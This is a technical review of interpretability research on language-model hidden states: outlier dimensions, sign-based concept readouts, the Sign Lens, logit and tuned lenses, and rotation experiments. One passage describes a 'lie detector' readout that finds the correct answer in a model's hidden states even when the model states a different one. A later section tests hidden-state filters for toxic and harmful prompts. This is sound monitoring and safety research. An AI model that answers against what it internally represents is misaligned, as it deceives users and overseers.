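Large values distort common ways of comparing hidden states. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two states match, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). The states (180, 1, −1) and (180, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but removing the first dimension changes it to −1.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few dimensions dominated the similarity between tokens' hidden states in four language models. Across random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, one dimension contributed 76% of the average similarity in the final layer of GPT-2, and one contributed 99.6% in the second-to-last layer of XLNet. Removing a single dimension from XLNet's final layer changed the similarity scores so much that the new scores explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. The dominant dimensions mostly responded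 to full stops and to the first position in the text.

Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed each dimension in the last few layers, changing one layer at a time. The dimensions that dominated similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect on those models' predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues did report damage in the same two models, but they disabled dimensions throughout the network. The weak effect near the output isn't a general rule, since later work on larger models found that last-layer outliers matter a great deal in Qwen-14B.

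A simple correction is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary by similar amounts. This brought similarity scores closer to human judgements of which words are alike in nearly every layer of the four models. Before standardisation, the final layers seemed to represent word meaning poorly because the dimensions carrying that information were too small to affect the score. After it, they did about as well as the middle layers.

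The same correction also improved a readout in a recent test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a method for reading from a model's hidden states which answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, even when the model gives a different one. The method averages the difference between the states of correct and incorrect options over questions the model can answer. This gives a direction, and the readout picks the option in a new question that scores highest along it. On Gemma-3, standardising each dimension raised the readout's score from 0.389 to 0.735, where guessing would give 0.25. This shows that a few large dimensions can badly obscure the others, but not that any single dimension encodes the correct answer, since the readout uses the whole state.

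Keeping only the sign of each value also prevents large dimensions from dominating, because every dimension then counts as +1 or −1. Unlike standardising, though, this compares each value with zero rather than with the dimension's own average. If a dimension varies between 170 and 190, its sign is always positive, so any information in that variation is lost.

### Classifying text with one dimension

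Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether a single dimension can do useful work when its actual value is available. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each model and task, they then did the following:

1. They took the final states of 500 training sentences and found the dimension with the highest variance.
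2. They tried 201 thresholds, from 50 below that dimension's average to 50 above it, and kept the threshold and direction that best separated the two classes in the training data.
3. They classified new sentences using only this dimension and threshold.

The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks, in percent.

| Model | Full state | One dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
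| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |

On film reviews, GPT-2's single dimension did almost as well as the full state (91.7% against 91.8%). But the averages make some of the weaker results look better than they are. The chosen dimension in Pythia-160M scored 68.3% on recognising paraphrases, slightly below the 68.4% from always giving the more common answer.

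The dimension with the highest variance did not always perform best. In BERT, it poorly predicted whether a passage answers a question, but the fifth-largest outlier came within 1% of the full model. Using the highest-scoring of the 768 dimensions for each task raises BERT's average to 82.2%, although this selection favours dimensions that score well by chance.

The main limitation is that all these models had been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task trains the final state to separate two classes, so it isn't too surprising that one dimension can end up carrying the answer. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were also the same before and after fine-tuning, whatever the task. Rudman and colleagues conclude that some models adapt the same few dimensions to different tasks. If so, a dimension might separate good reviews from bad ones in one copy of GPT-2 and paraphrases from other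 sentence pairs in another, so it wouldn't have a single meaning across both copies.

### Searching for informative dimensions of any size

A dimension can be informative without having large values. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, searched for small sets of dimensions that carry grammatical properties of words, such as number or tense. Their probe models the states of each class (singular and plural nouns, for example) as a multivariate bell curve. They can test a subset of dimensions by dropping the others from the fitted curve, without training a new probe. This makes it practical to start with the most informative dimension and keep adding whichever one helps most.

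Across 36 languages, a few dimensions were enough to reliably recover most of the grammatical properties tested. The information was concentrated in fewer dimensions in fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, than in BERT. This is some of the best early evidence that individual dimensions can be informative without fine-tuning, but grammatical categories cover much less than concepts in general.

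In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2022) raised two problems with this kind of search. First, researchers usually rank dimensions with a probe and then judge the ranking by the same probe's accuracy, so a good score could come from a good ranking or just from a good probe. Second, they showed that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses, so a probe may rank a dimension highly even if changing it would not affect the output.

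Bag of Dims treats the size of a dimension's value as the strength of a concept, which is also risky. The largest values are almost constant, and other large values often reflect how common a word is, its position in the text, or a task from fine-tuning. A value of 5 might be exceptional in one dimension and ordinary in another, so a value's size means little until we compare it with what is normal for that dimension.

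## How much can be predicted from signs alone?

Replacing each value in a hidden state with its sign (+1 or −1) keeps enough information to recover a language model's preferred next token about half of the time, and to recognise many broad concepts nearly as well as the full values do. Most of the evidence comes from *The Signs Were Always There*, the paper behind Bag of Dims. Its tasks differ a lot in difficulty, sample size and what counts as a right answer, so a score of 0.9 on one can be a weaker result than 50% on another.

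### Predicting the next token

The first test sets every magnitude in the final hidden state to 1, then applies the LM head as usual. The toy state for "Paris" shows what can go wrong. The LM head's weights for "is" were (0.5, −1.0, 0.0, 2.0). Suppose its weights for "was" are (0.5, −0.5, 0.0, 0.5).

| | State | Logit of "is" | Logit of "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full values | (1.3, −2.0, −0.5, −0.1) | 2.45 | 1.6 |
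| Signs only | (1, −1, −1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signs of the two largest values | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With signs only, the model would switch to "was", because dimension 4 was close to zero and now counts as much as dimension 2. Setting the two smaller values to zero restores the original choice.

The Bag of Dims paper reports the real test on 200 prompts for each of four models. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the full model's top prediction was also the sign version's top prediction, or was among its top five. The last two columns use the signs of only the 800 largest dimensions.

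| Model | Dimensions | All signs, top 1 | All signs, top 5 | 800 largest, top 1 | 800 largest, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 65 | 93.5 | 75.5 | 93 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 52 | 80 | 64 | 89 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 42 | 67 | 48.5 | 79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 36.5 | 55.5 | 50.5 | 75.5 |

These percentages measure agreement with the model, not correctness. The unaltered state scores 100% by definition, although no language model always predicts the next word of a text correctly. If a model wrongly continued "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the sign version's choice of "Sydney" would count as a match. With only 200 prompts, each figure is uncertain by up to about seven percentage points either way.

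The models choose among 32,000 to 262,000 tokens, so even 36.5% is far above chance. It matters which dimension has which sign, since a control that shuffled the signs among the dimensions reduced top-1 and top-5 agreement to zero on every model. But this control is weak, because shuffling destroys almost everything the state holds. It also can't show that the stored axes are special, because along almost any axes, the signs of a long vector's coordinates form a vector that points in roughly the same direction as the original.

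Keeping only the 800 largest dimensions raised top-1 agreement by 6.5 to 14 points. This no longer tests signs alone, because finding the largest dimensions requires knowing their magnitudes. Each dimension now has three possible values (+1, −1 and 0) instead of two. The paper concludes that small dimensions act as noise, but the toy example suggests that rounding is what makes them harmful. At its true size, dimension 4 contributed a modest −0.2 to the logit of "is", and it did damage only after rounding made it ten times larger.

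An earlier version of the paper also tried to predict the next token without the LM head. For each dimension, it took the most common sign among the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt, then ranked the whole vocabulary by agreement with that pattern. The right token was among the top 100 for 53–62.5% of prompts on three models, and among the top 4,096 for 80.5–90%. For Mistral 7B, 4,096 tokens are an eighth of the vocabulary. A fixed list of the 4,096 most common tokens would also contain a large share of the next tokens in ordinary text, so we'd need to compare the results with such a list to know how much the signs contribute.

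### Recognising concepts in running text

Bag of Dims detects concepts without the LM head. To find the dimensions for "animal", it runs about 50 animal words through the model one at a time. It gives each dimension a per-dimension score, which measures how well that dimension's sign alone separates these words from the rest of the vocabulary, and keeps the dimensions that score above 0.75. It then scores a new token by the fraction of these dimensions that have the expected sign.

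A word's hidden state could be quite different in a text than in isolation, because attention mixes in information from neighbouring words. To check this, one experiment scored 25,600 tokens from 200 texts, using the sets built from isolated words. The mean AUC was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, depending on the model.

The scores depend on how one builds the sets. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.72 to 0.86 on three models, using words without the usual start-of-text marker that the current method puts before each one. On Gemma 3-4B, leaving out the marker cuts the number of concepts with at least one good dimension from 175 to 137.

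About 58% of dimensions have the same sign in a text as they had when the word stood alone. This is only 8 percentage points above chance, but small advantages add up over many dimensions. Suppose a concept has 300 dimensions, each of which matches for 58% of the concept's words and 50% of other words. A word that belongs to the concept would match on 174 dimensions on average, and any other word on 150. If the dimensions were independent, the AUC would be about 0.98. The real dimensions in a set should match more than 58% of the time, because most dimensions that flip sign have small values and fall below the threshold for inclusion. The measured AUC is nevertheless lower, which suggests that the dimensions' errors are partly shared or that other words match more than half of the time.

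This test doesn't show that the signs reflect what a word means in its sentence, because a list of animal words would also pick out "dog" wherever it appeared. A harder test would use words whose meaning changes while the token stays the same.

### Words with two meanings

*The Signs Were Always There* tests 77 ambiguous words, each in one sentence where it belongs to a concept and one where it doesn't. A case counts as correct if the word matches the concept's signs better in the first sentence. Since the token is identical in both, any difference must come from the context. Not every tokenizer could handle every word, so 40 to 70 cases remained per model.

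For "train", 93% of the "vehicle" dimensions in Qwen 3.5-4B had the expected sign when the word meant a vehicle, compared with 45% in a phrase like "train the network". The readout failed on "copper", which matched the "metal" signs on 78% of dimensions when it meant the metal and on 92% when it didn't. Most failures involved words with two concrete, related meanings, which are common among names for metals and body parts.

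Overall, the four models got 69%, 81%, 82% and 83% of cases right, where guessing would give 50%. Even the weakest result, 48 out of 70, is very unlikely to be luck. These figures use whichever threshold for including dimensions worked best on each model, but accuracy hardly changed between thresholds of 0.55 and 0.70.

The difference between the two sentences was usually much smaller than for "train". On average, the match was only 1.5 to 4.4 percentage points better in the right sentence, or 5 to 13 extra matches in a set of 300 dimensions. A difference this small can be enough to rank two sentences with the same word, but a detector has to judge each sentence on its own against a fixed threshold. In the earlier version of the paper, the AUC for all words together was 0.74–0.77 on three models and 0.67 on the fourth.

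Some of the successes may also partly reflect grammar, since "train" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other. Scoring the same sentences for an unrelated noun concept, such as "fruit", would test this. If "train" also scored higher for "fruit" when it meant a vehicle, the readout would be detecting nouns.

### The Sign Lens and its predecessors

The Sign Lens applies the same counting to whole words instead of concepts. It takes the hidden state at the last position of a prompt, compares its signs with a stored sign pattern for every token in the vocabulary, and lists the tokens whose patterns match on the most dimensions. The patterns for all 152,000 tokens of Qwen3-32B at one layer take up only 93 megabytes.

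The Bag of Dims paper gives two examples from Mistral 7B, using prompts about the capitals of France and Japan. The table lists the closest tokens in Latin script at four depths, where 50% means halfway through the layers.

| Depth | Prompt about France | Prompt about Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | capital, city, currency | capital, city, cities |
| 38% | London, Madrid, Paris | Delhi, London, Tokyo |
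| 50% | Spain, France, Italy | Japan, Spain, Germany |
| 75% | Paris, France, Europe | Tokyo, Japan, Cuba |

The readouts move from the type of answer to some candidates and then to the answer itself, which could reflect a line of reasoning. They could also partly echo the input, since "capital", "France" and "Japan" are words in the prompts. "London" and "Delhi" are harder to explain as echoes. Two prompts on one model are only an illustration, and we'd need many more to know whether this order is typical.

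Researchers have been reading intermediate layers as words since 2020, when the logit lens appeared. It leaves out everything that later layers would add to the state, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix straight away:

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) · W

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that its top prediction for BLOOM and OPT-125M was often the input token in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 and systematically favoured some tokens. Its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

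Belrose and colleagues trace these failures partly to later layers, whose additions don't average out to zero, and partly to representations that change from layer to layer. Outlier dimensions make this worse because they are present in some layers and absent in others. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = Norm(A · h + b) · W

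Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is this prediction rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't use. The lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens on every model family tested, but for a model with 4,096 dimensions, training has to fit almost 17 million entries per layer for A alone.

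The tuned lens's learned correction doesn't always improve on the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both methods to language models that receive images, using the hidden states for pieces of the image. On one pair of language and vision models, it reports interpretability scores of 7.1% for the logit lens, 8.9% for the tuned lens, and 62.3% for its own method. On the other three pairs, the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens.

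The Sign Lens needs no learned matrix, and outlier dimensions can't dominate it. But it finds the tokens whose sign patterns most resemble that of the current state, whereas the logit lens and the tuned lens estimate which token the model would predict next. The most similar token may be the answer, a related word or a word from the prompt. A fair comparison would run all three lenses on the same prompts and record how often, and at which layer, each one finds the model's eventual answer.

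### Choosing from a fixed set of answers

A readout is easier to score if it only has to choose among a fixed set of candidates, such as the names of capitals. The Bag of Dims paper reports such a test, using factual questions on eight models. The readout compares the signs of the hidden state with each candidate's pattern and picks the candidate with the most matches. Accuracy reached 68–80%, at a layer between 74% and 89% of the way through the model.

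How impressive this accuracy is depends on the number of candidates, since guessing would be right 25% of the time with four candidates and 2% of the time with fifty. Picking the best layer for each model also slightly inflates the results. But the readout isn't limited to transformers, because two of the eight models, Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-4-3B, have other architectures and reached similar accuracy.

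The number of matches also measures confidence. If "Paris" matches on 70% of dimensions and "London" on 60%, the margin is 10 points, and the answer is probably more reliable than if "London" had matched on 69%. The table shows how well this margin separates right from wrong answers at one late layer of each model. The last column gives accuracy on the half of the questions with the largest margins.

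| Model | Accuracy, all questions | AUC of the margin | Accuracy, confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 73% | 0.98 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 0.92 | 98% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 80% | 0.91 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 69% | 0.91 | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68% | 0.91 | 96% |
| RWKV-4-3B | 67% | 0.89 | 94% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 72% | 0.86 | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 0.73 | 85% |

For Mistral 7B, these figures imply an accuracy of only about 40% on the less confident half, so the margin is informative. The margin is least informative for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, where the less confident half would still be about 65% correct.

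The paper describes the margin as a calibrated confidence, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. If the margin were calibrated, a margin of 10 points could be converted into a probability, such as 90%, and answers with that margin would be correct that often. The AUC only measures whether answers with larger margins tend to be better. The margin also helps to judge the readout's answers rather than what the model writes. A model can write the correct answer when the readout picks the wrong one, so a small margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model is about to make a mistake.

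### Toxic and harmful prompts

A developer could, in principle, use hidden states to detect a dangerous request before the model writes anything, because the model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first token.

*The Signs Were Always There* tests this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings rated for toxicity. It fits a sign count and a linear probe to labelled examples and scores both on held-out examples. At its best layer, the sign count had an AUC of 0.90–0.93 across the eight models, compared with 0.91–0.95 for the probe. On Mamba-2.8B, the count was slightly better (0.92 against 0.91). Much earlier in the models, mostly 12% of the way through the layers, the count already reached 0.80–0.89.

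Once labels are available, learning a precise weight for each dimension adds little to detecting toxicity. This doesn't show that the model represents toxicity as more than the presence of certain words. Many toxic texts contain insults or slurs, so a simple list of such words might also do well. A readout is most likely to depend on individual words in the early layers, where the model has done little processing.

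A smaller test used harmful requests and guarded against this problem by including harmless prompts with alarming wording as well as ordinary harmless prompts. At 12% depth, the AUC was 0.81–0.99 against the ordinary prompts and 0.78–0.95 against the alarming ones. Taking the better of two early layers for each model raises the range for ordinary prompts to 0.93–0.99.

Each group had only ten prompts, which gives 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so a single pair changes the AUC by 0.01. At an AUC of 0.9, the margin of error is about 0.15 in either direction. Differences between models, or between neighbouring layers of one model, therefore mean very little. On Mistral 7B, the AUC against ordinary prompts was 0.93, 0.86, 0.92 and 1.00 at four successive early depths, and most of this variation could be chance.

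The sample does support the weaker conclusion that the signs hold some information. If they held none, even an AUC of 0.78 would be unusual with ten prompts per group, and all eight models did at least that well at 12% depth. The models were all given the same prompts, though, so their results are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Ten harmless prompts are also too few to estimate how often a filter would block harmless requests. A filter that wrongly flagged a quarter of such requests would still let all ten through about 6% of the time.

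### What the magnitudes add

Magnitudes seem to matter most when many tokens have similar logits. Replacing every hidden-state value with its sign (1 or −1) easily reverses the small differences between those logits, and it changed the model's top-ranked token for 35–63.5% of prompts. Adding information about which 800 dimensions had the largest magnitudes recovered only 11–30% of the lost agreement, so most of the loss came from finer differences in magnitude.

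Sign errors matter less for broad concepts, since a few wrong signs among hundreds rarely change the result. On isolated words, a small neural network trained on the hidden states beat sign counting by at most 0.0053 in AUC on any of the four models. In running text, a value's magnitude helps to show whether its sign is reliable, because the signs that flip mostly belong to small values. This could matter for ambiguous words, where a handful of dimensions often decides the result.

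For factual questions, the margin between the top two answers is a useful measure of confidence even when it is computed from signs alone. Scoring the same questions with the full values would show how many of the wrong answers are due to discarding magnitudes. On toxicity, the trained probe's advantage over the sign count was at most 0.04. The probe also learned a separate weight for each dimension, so even that small gain can't be attributed to magnitudes alone. The test of harmful requests could not detect an advantage of this size because its margin of error is several times larger.

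## Would randomly rotated axes read just as well?

Counting the signs of many dimensions would probably work along random axes too, because the signs of a long vector preserve most of its direction whichever axes we use. So the success of sign counts is not, on its own, evidence that the model's stored axes are special. A drop in the scores of single dimensions after a random rotation could be such evidence, but Nalagatla and colleagues don't report that test.

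### Signs preserve angles along any axes

If two hidden states are 60 degrees apart, their coordinates along a randomly chosen axis have different signs a third of the time. The sign of a coordinate depends on which side of the boundary perpendicular to the axis the state is on, so the signs differ only if the boundary passes between the two states. In the plane that contains both states, the boundary is a line through the origin, equally likely to lie at any angle over 180 degrees, and it separates the states over 60 of those degrees.

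If two vectors are at an angle θ (in radians), their components along a random axis have the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, used this rule to compress vectors into strings of bits that preserve the angles between them. Computer scientists call the technique sign random projection.

With 2,560 random axes, as many as Qwen 3.5-4B has dimensions, two vectors 60 degrees apart would have the same sign on about 1,707 axes (67%). Unrelated vectors, at about 90 degrees, would have the same sign on about 1,280 (50%). If the axes are roughly independent, the count for unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of about 25, so the count for the 60-degree pair is about 17 standard deviations higher. The signs also give a good estimate of the angle. *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections*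 (2023) gives the variance of this estimate as θ(π − θ)/k for an angle θ and k random axes, so the standard error for the 60-degree pair is about 1.7 degrees.

In the Bag of Dims experiments, about 58% of dimensions had the same sign in running text as when the word stood alone. Any two vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.25, or about 76 degrees apart, would match in sign that often along random axes. Weak similarity between the two states could therefore produce the 58% figure even if no single dimension meant anything.

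### Outliers and constant offsets

We can also ask how closely a state's signs resemble the state itself. The cosine between a state h and its sign vector is the sum of the absolute values divided by √D times the state's length:

cos(h, sign(h)) = (|h₁| + … + |h_D|) / (√D · √(h₁² + … + h_D²))

If a hidden state's coordinates follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine between the hidden state and its sign vector is about 0.80. If one of 2,560 coordinates is 100 times as large as the standard deviation of the rest, the cosine drops to about 0.38, because the sign vector gives every coordinate the same magnitude. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the axes and brings the cosine back to about 0.80.

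Engineers use random rotation when they compress vectors. *VQ-bench* (2026) describes it as a way to make coordinates nearly Gaussian before rounding them to signs. DRIVE, an algorithm that *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms* (2026) analyses, rotates a vector, keeps only the signs of its coordinates, multiplies them by the average absolute value, and rotates the result back.

The next-token test could use the same procedure in place of the signs of stored dimensions. Suppose the final state, the rows of the unembedding matrix and the rotated-back sign vector are all scaled to length 1. The sign vector would then be 0.8 times the state plus 0.6 times an error in a more or less random direction. If one token's row has a cosine with the state that is 0.05 higher than another's, the first token would lead by 0.04, and the error would typically change that lead by about 0.017. The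 first token would stay ahead about 99% of the time, but only about 68% of the time if the difference in cosine were 0.01. So random axes should often reproduce the model's top token and fail when logits are close, much as the stored axes do. They might well do better for states with large outliers.

But a rotation can also make concepts harder to read. Suppose one dimension is always 100 and the other 2,559 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On the stored axes, only the constant dimension has an uninformative sign. A rotation spreads that constant across all the axes, typically adding about 2 or −2 to each. A coordinate with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 is positive about 98% of the time, so its sign carries very little information. Subtracting each dimension's average before rotating avoids this problem.

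### Rotated signs in search engines

The most direct recent comparisons come from vector search. An embedding model turns each text or image into a vector, and a search engine finds the stored vectors closest to a query's vector. Keeping only the sign of each number shrinks a 768-number vector to 96 bytes. Engineers disagree about whether to rotate the vectors first. The RaBitQ system applies a random rotation, while QuIVer keeps the original axes.

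Xiao and Cao (2026) compared both choices in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* For each of 160 queries, they took the true nearest neighbour and checked whether the compressed vectors still ranked it ahead of each of the other candidates in a group of 32. The table gives the share of comparisons that were wrong, counting ties as errors.

| Vectors | Information kept per dimension | Stored axes | Rotated axes |
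|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere text embeddings | sign | 8.89% | 15.58% |
| Cohere text embeddings | sign and one bit for size | 5.83% | 8.81% |
| GIST image descriptors | sign | 100% | 14.80% |
| GIST image descriptors | sign and one bit for size | 35.83% | 9.33% |

GIST is an older, hand-designed way to describe images. Its values measure the strength of patterns and can't be negative, so they all have the same sign and every comparison ends in a tie. Rotating the axes produces a mix of signs, which fixes most of the problem. For the trained Cohere model, the stored axes are clearly better than random ones.

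Whether rotation helps also depends on what is measured. With two bits per dimension, rotation raised the rank correlation between Cohere's approximate and true distances from 0.747 to 0.907, but it also produced 50% more errors in picking the nearest neighbour. Picking the nearest neighbour involves comparing distances from the same query, and along the stored axes the errors in those distances tended to cancel. A test of rotated concept readouts should therefore score the decisions based on the readout as well as how well the readout preserves angles.

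The earlier study *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* (Xiao, 2026) found that the effect of rotation depends on the vectors. Across 12 datasets, the best predictor of the effect was how balanced the signs were. Rotation helped when many dimensions nearly always had the same sign, and made little difference when the signs were already balanced. Xiao also helped build QuIVer, and so has some stake in the stored axes, but still reports that rotation can help.

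The Cohere result is good evidence that signs taken along a trained model's stored axes can work better than signs taken along random ones. But developers train such embedding models to place similar texts close together, and they don't train a chatbot's hidden states that way. A search engine can also find the right documents even if none of its dimensions has a meaning people could name.

### The case for reading dimensions one at a time

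Nalagatla and colleagues give several other reasons for reading dimensions separately. Their shuffled-sign control doesn't show that the original axes read better than rotated ones. A shuffled sign vector is almost perpendicular to the original whichever axes are used, so shuffling would do the same damage after a rotation.

Nalagatla and colleagues also compared a linear probe to a small neural network with 128 hidden neurons. If the meaning of one dimension depended on the values of others, the network should have scored higher. But its mean AUC was about 0.003 below the probe's with 100 examples per concept, and it was still slightly behind with 4,000. They conclude that structure across dimensions adds nothing of practical use, and describe the probe as axis-aligned.

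But a linear probe already combines dimensions, so the result shows only that a weighted sum is enough, whichever axes we use. The probe's AUC was also already above 0.99, so the network had almost no room to do better.

Among the dimensions that best separated a concept, 91–98% had a probe weight with the expected sign. This should also happen along most axes. Suppose a model has two dimensions, and words for a concept differ from other words by (2, −1) on average. A probe with weights (1.5, −1) matches both signs. If we rotate the model by 53 degrees, as in the earlier example, the difference becomes (2, 1) and the weights become (1.7, 0.6), so both signs still match. They match because the two vectors point in similar directions, and a rotation doesn't change the angle between them.

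Another argument is that the dimensions share almost no information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one dimension's sign tells us about another's, from 0 bits if it tells us nothing to 1 bit if it fully determines a sign that was equally likely to be positive or negative. On isolated words, random pairs of dimensions averaged between 0.0003 and 0.0036 bits, depending on the model. These values are small but not all negligible. For signs that are each positive half of the time, 0.003 bits means that they either match or differ about 53% of the time. If the underlying values follow a bell curve, their correlation is about 0.1 in size.

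Correlations of this size matter when there are thousands of dimensions. In the embedding models Xiao studied, typical correlations between dimensions were only 0.04–0.11, but together they contributed 30–50% of the signal that the dimensions' signs preserve about which vectors are similar.

They could also explain some of the errors in sign counts. In the earlier example, a concept with 300 dimensions had an AUC of about 0.98 if the dimensions were independent. In running text, Qwen 3.5-4B's dimensions shared 0.0009 bits on average, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.035 between balanced signs. If all 300 dimensions were correlated this much and their errors always added up, the AUC would fall to about 0.72. In practice some errors should cancel, so the AUC would fall less.

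Axes aren't meaningful just because the values along them are weakly correlated. For any set of hidden states, principal component analysis finds axes along which the values are uncorrelated, whether or not anyone can interpret those axes.

Nalagatla and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They claim functional independence, meaning that combining dimensions has no practical value for reading a concept, rather than strict statistical independence. That is a sensible claim about how to build a detector, but it doesn't establish anything about the axes, because the probe and the network would do just as well on rotated states. Sign counting does depend on the axes, so we would need its score along rotated axes to know how much of its success the stored axes explain.

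The comparison with untrained models in Bag of Dims has the same limitation. With random weights, the best dimension for a concept scored 0.60–0.68 on average, against 0.76–0.84 for the trained versions of the same three models. In each untrained model, at most 11 of the 175 concepts had a dimension that scored above 0.75. Training evidently creates the structure that Bag of Dims measures, but it also gives related words similar hidden states, which would raise the scores along random axes as well.

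One set of results may even be evidence that the stored axes aren't special. Attention heads pass information between tokens as value vectors, which the model computes by multiplying the hidden state by a learned matrix, so each value dimension is a weighted sum of many hidden-state dimensions. The best value dimension for a concept scored 0.84–0.90 on average across four language models, about the same as the best hidden-state dimension. Nalagatla and colleagues take this to mean that attention preserves the axis-aligned structure. A simpler explanation is that many directions separate concepts about equally well, although the value directions are learned, not random.

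### How high a single random axis could score

The per-dimension score is (1 + |p − q|)/2, where p is the share of a concept's words for which the dimension is positive and q is the share of all other tokens for which it is positive. If a dimension is positive for exactly half of the other tokens, it can't score above 0.75, even when it has the same sign for every word in the concept. For a dimension to score 0.87, at most 26% of other tokens can have the same sign as the concept's words. High scores therefore require dimensions that have the same sign for a large majority of the vocabulary.

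Random axes can lean this way too, if the average hidden state is far from zero. To see how well one might score, we can measure positions along each axis in standard deviations of the whole vocabulary:

1. Suppose that, after subtracting the average state, two words from the same concept have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Along a typical random axis, the concept's average then lies about 0.7 away from the vocabulary's average.
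2. Among 2,560 random axes, chance will place about seven with a gap three times as large, or 2.1.
3. Suppose that on one of these axes the vocabulary's average is at −1 and the concept's is at 1.1. About 16% of other tokens are positive.
4. The concept's words spread around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.7, so about 94% of them are positive.

The score is (1 + 0.94 − 0.16)/2 = 0.89, slightly above the 0.85–0.88 that the best stored dimensions reach. Random axes would do worse if concept words have less similar states or if the average state is closer to zero. The calculation shows that a score near 0.87 doesn't require special axes, but we would have to measure both stored and random axes to know whether the stored ones do better.

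### Rotation experiments on image networks

Researchers studying image networks have disagreed about this since before transformers existed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. In both cases, the top images had something obvious in common, such as digits with a similar stroke. They concluded that the meaning lay in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

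Their evidence came from looking at a few top images, which is a lenient test because a direction can have ten similar images at the top and unrelated ones further down. This evidence also doesn't include a count of how many units or directions people could interpret.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted concept detectors before and after rotating the axes. They studied 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as lamps, grass or stripes. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was large enough. After a random rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they rotated the axes gradually, larger rotations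 left fewer detectors. In a longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation substantially reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

The rotated layer kept all the information that the rest of the network needed, since the next layer could undo the rotation. A network can therefore classify well without interpretable axes, which is also the main problem with using detection scores to defend a transformer's stored axes. But the experiment does show that stored axes can be far more interpretable than random ones. AlexNet's architecture favors its stored axes because it applies a nonlinearity to each unit separately, whereas a transformer's residual stream has no such nonlinearity.

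Stored axes may not be the best available, even where they are better than random ones. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied an early layer of ResNet50, another image network. For each of the layer's 256 neurons, they measured how similar the five most activating images were to one another, then did the same for directions pointing to clusters of activations. The top images were more similar for the cluster directions. When they instead added the activations of two neurons, most pairs were less interpretable than the better neuron alone, though a good fraction were more interpretable.

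The clusters also beat the neurons in untrained networks, so some of their advantage comes from grouping similar images, not from anything the network learned. Klindt and colleagues fitted these directions to the activations, so the results provide little evidence about random axes.

### Axes learned from the data

Independent component analysis (ICA) is another way to look for better axes. Engineers developed it to separate sounds, such as voices, when each microphone has recorded a different mixture of them. It centres the data and rescales it to vary equally in every direction, then searches for a rotation that makes the values along each axis look as unlike a bell curve as possible. This works because a mixture of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the individual signals do.

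Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, applied ICA to two Llama 3 models. They recorded a hidden state for each of 250,000 words from text that the model had generated. For the larger model, they reduced the 8,192 dimensions to 512 before running ICA. They gave GPT-4o 30 words from one end of each component and asked it to name the component. More than 20 components covered particular languages, more than 15 covered geographical categories such as rivers and islands, and others covered musical instruments or medicines.

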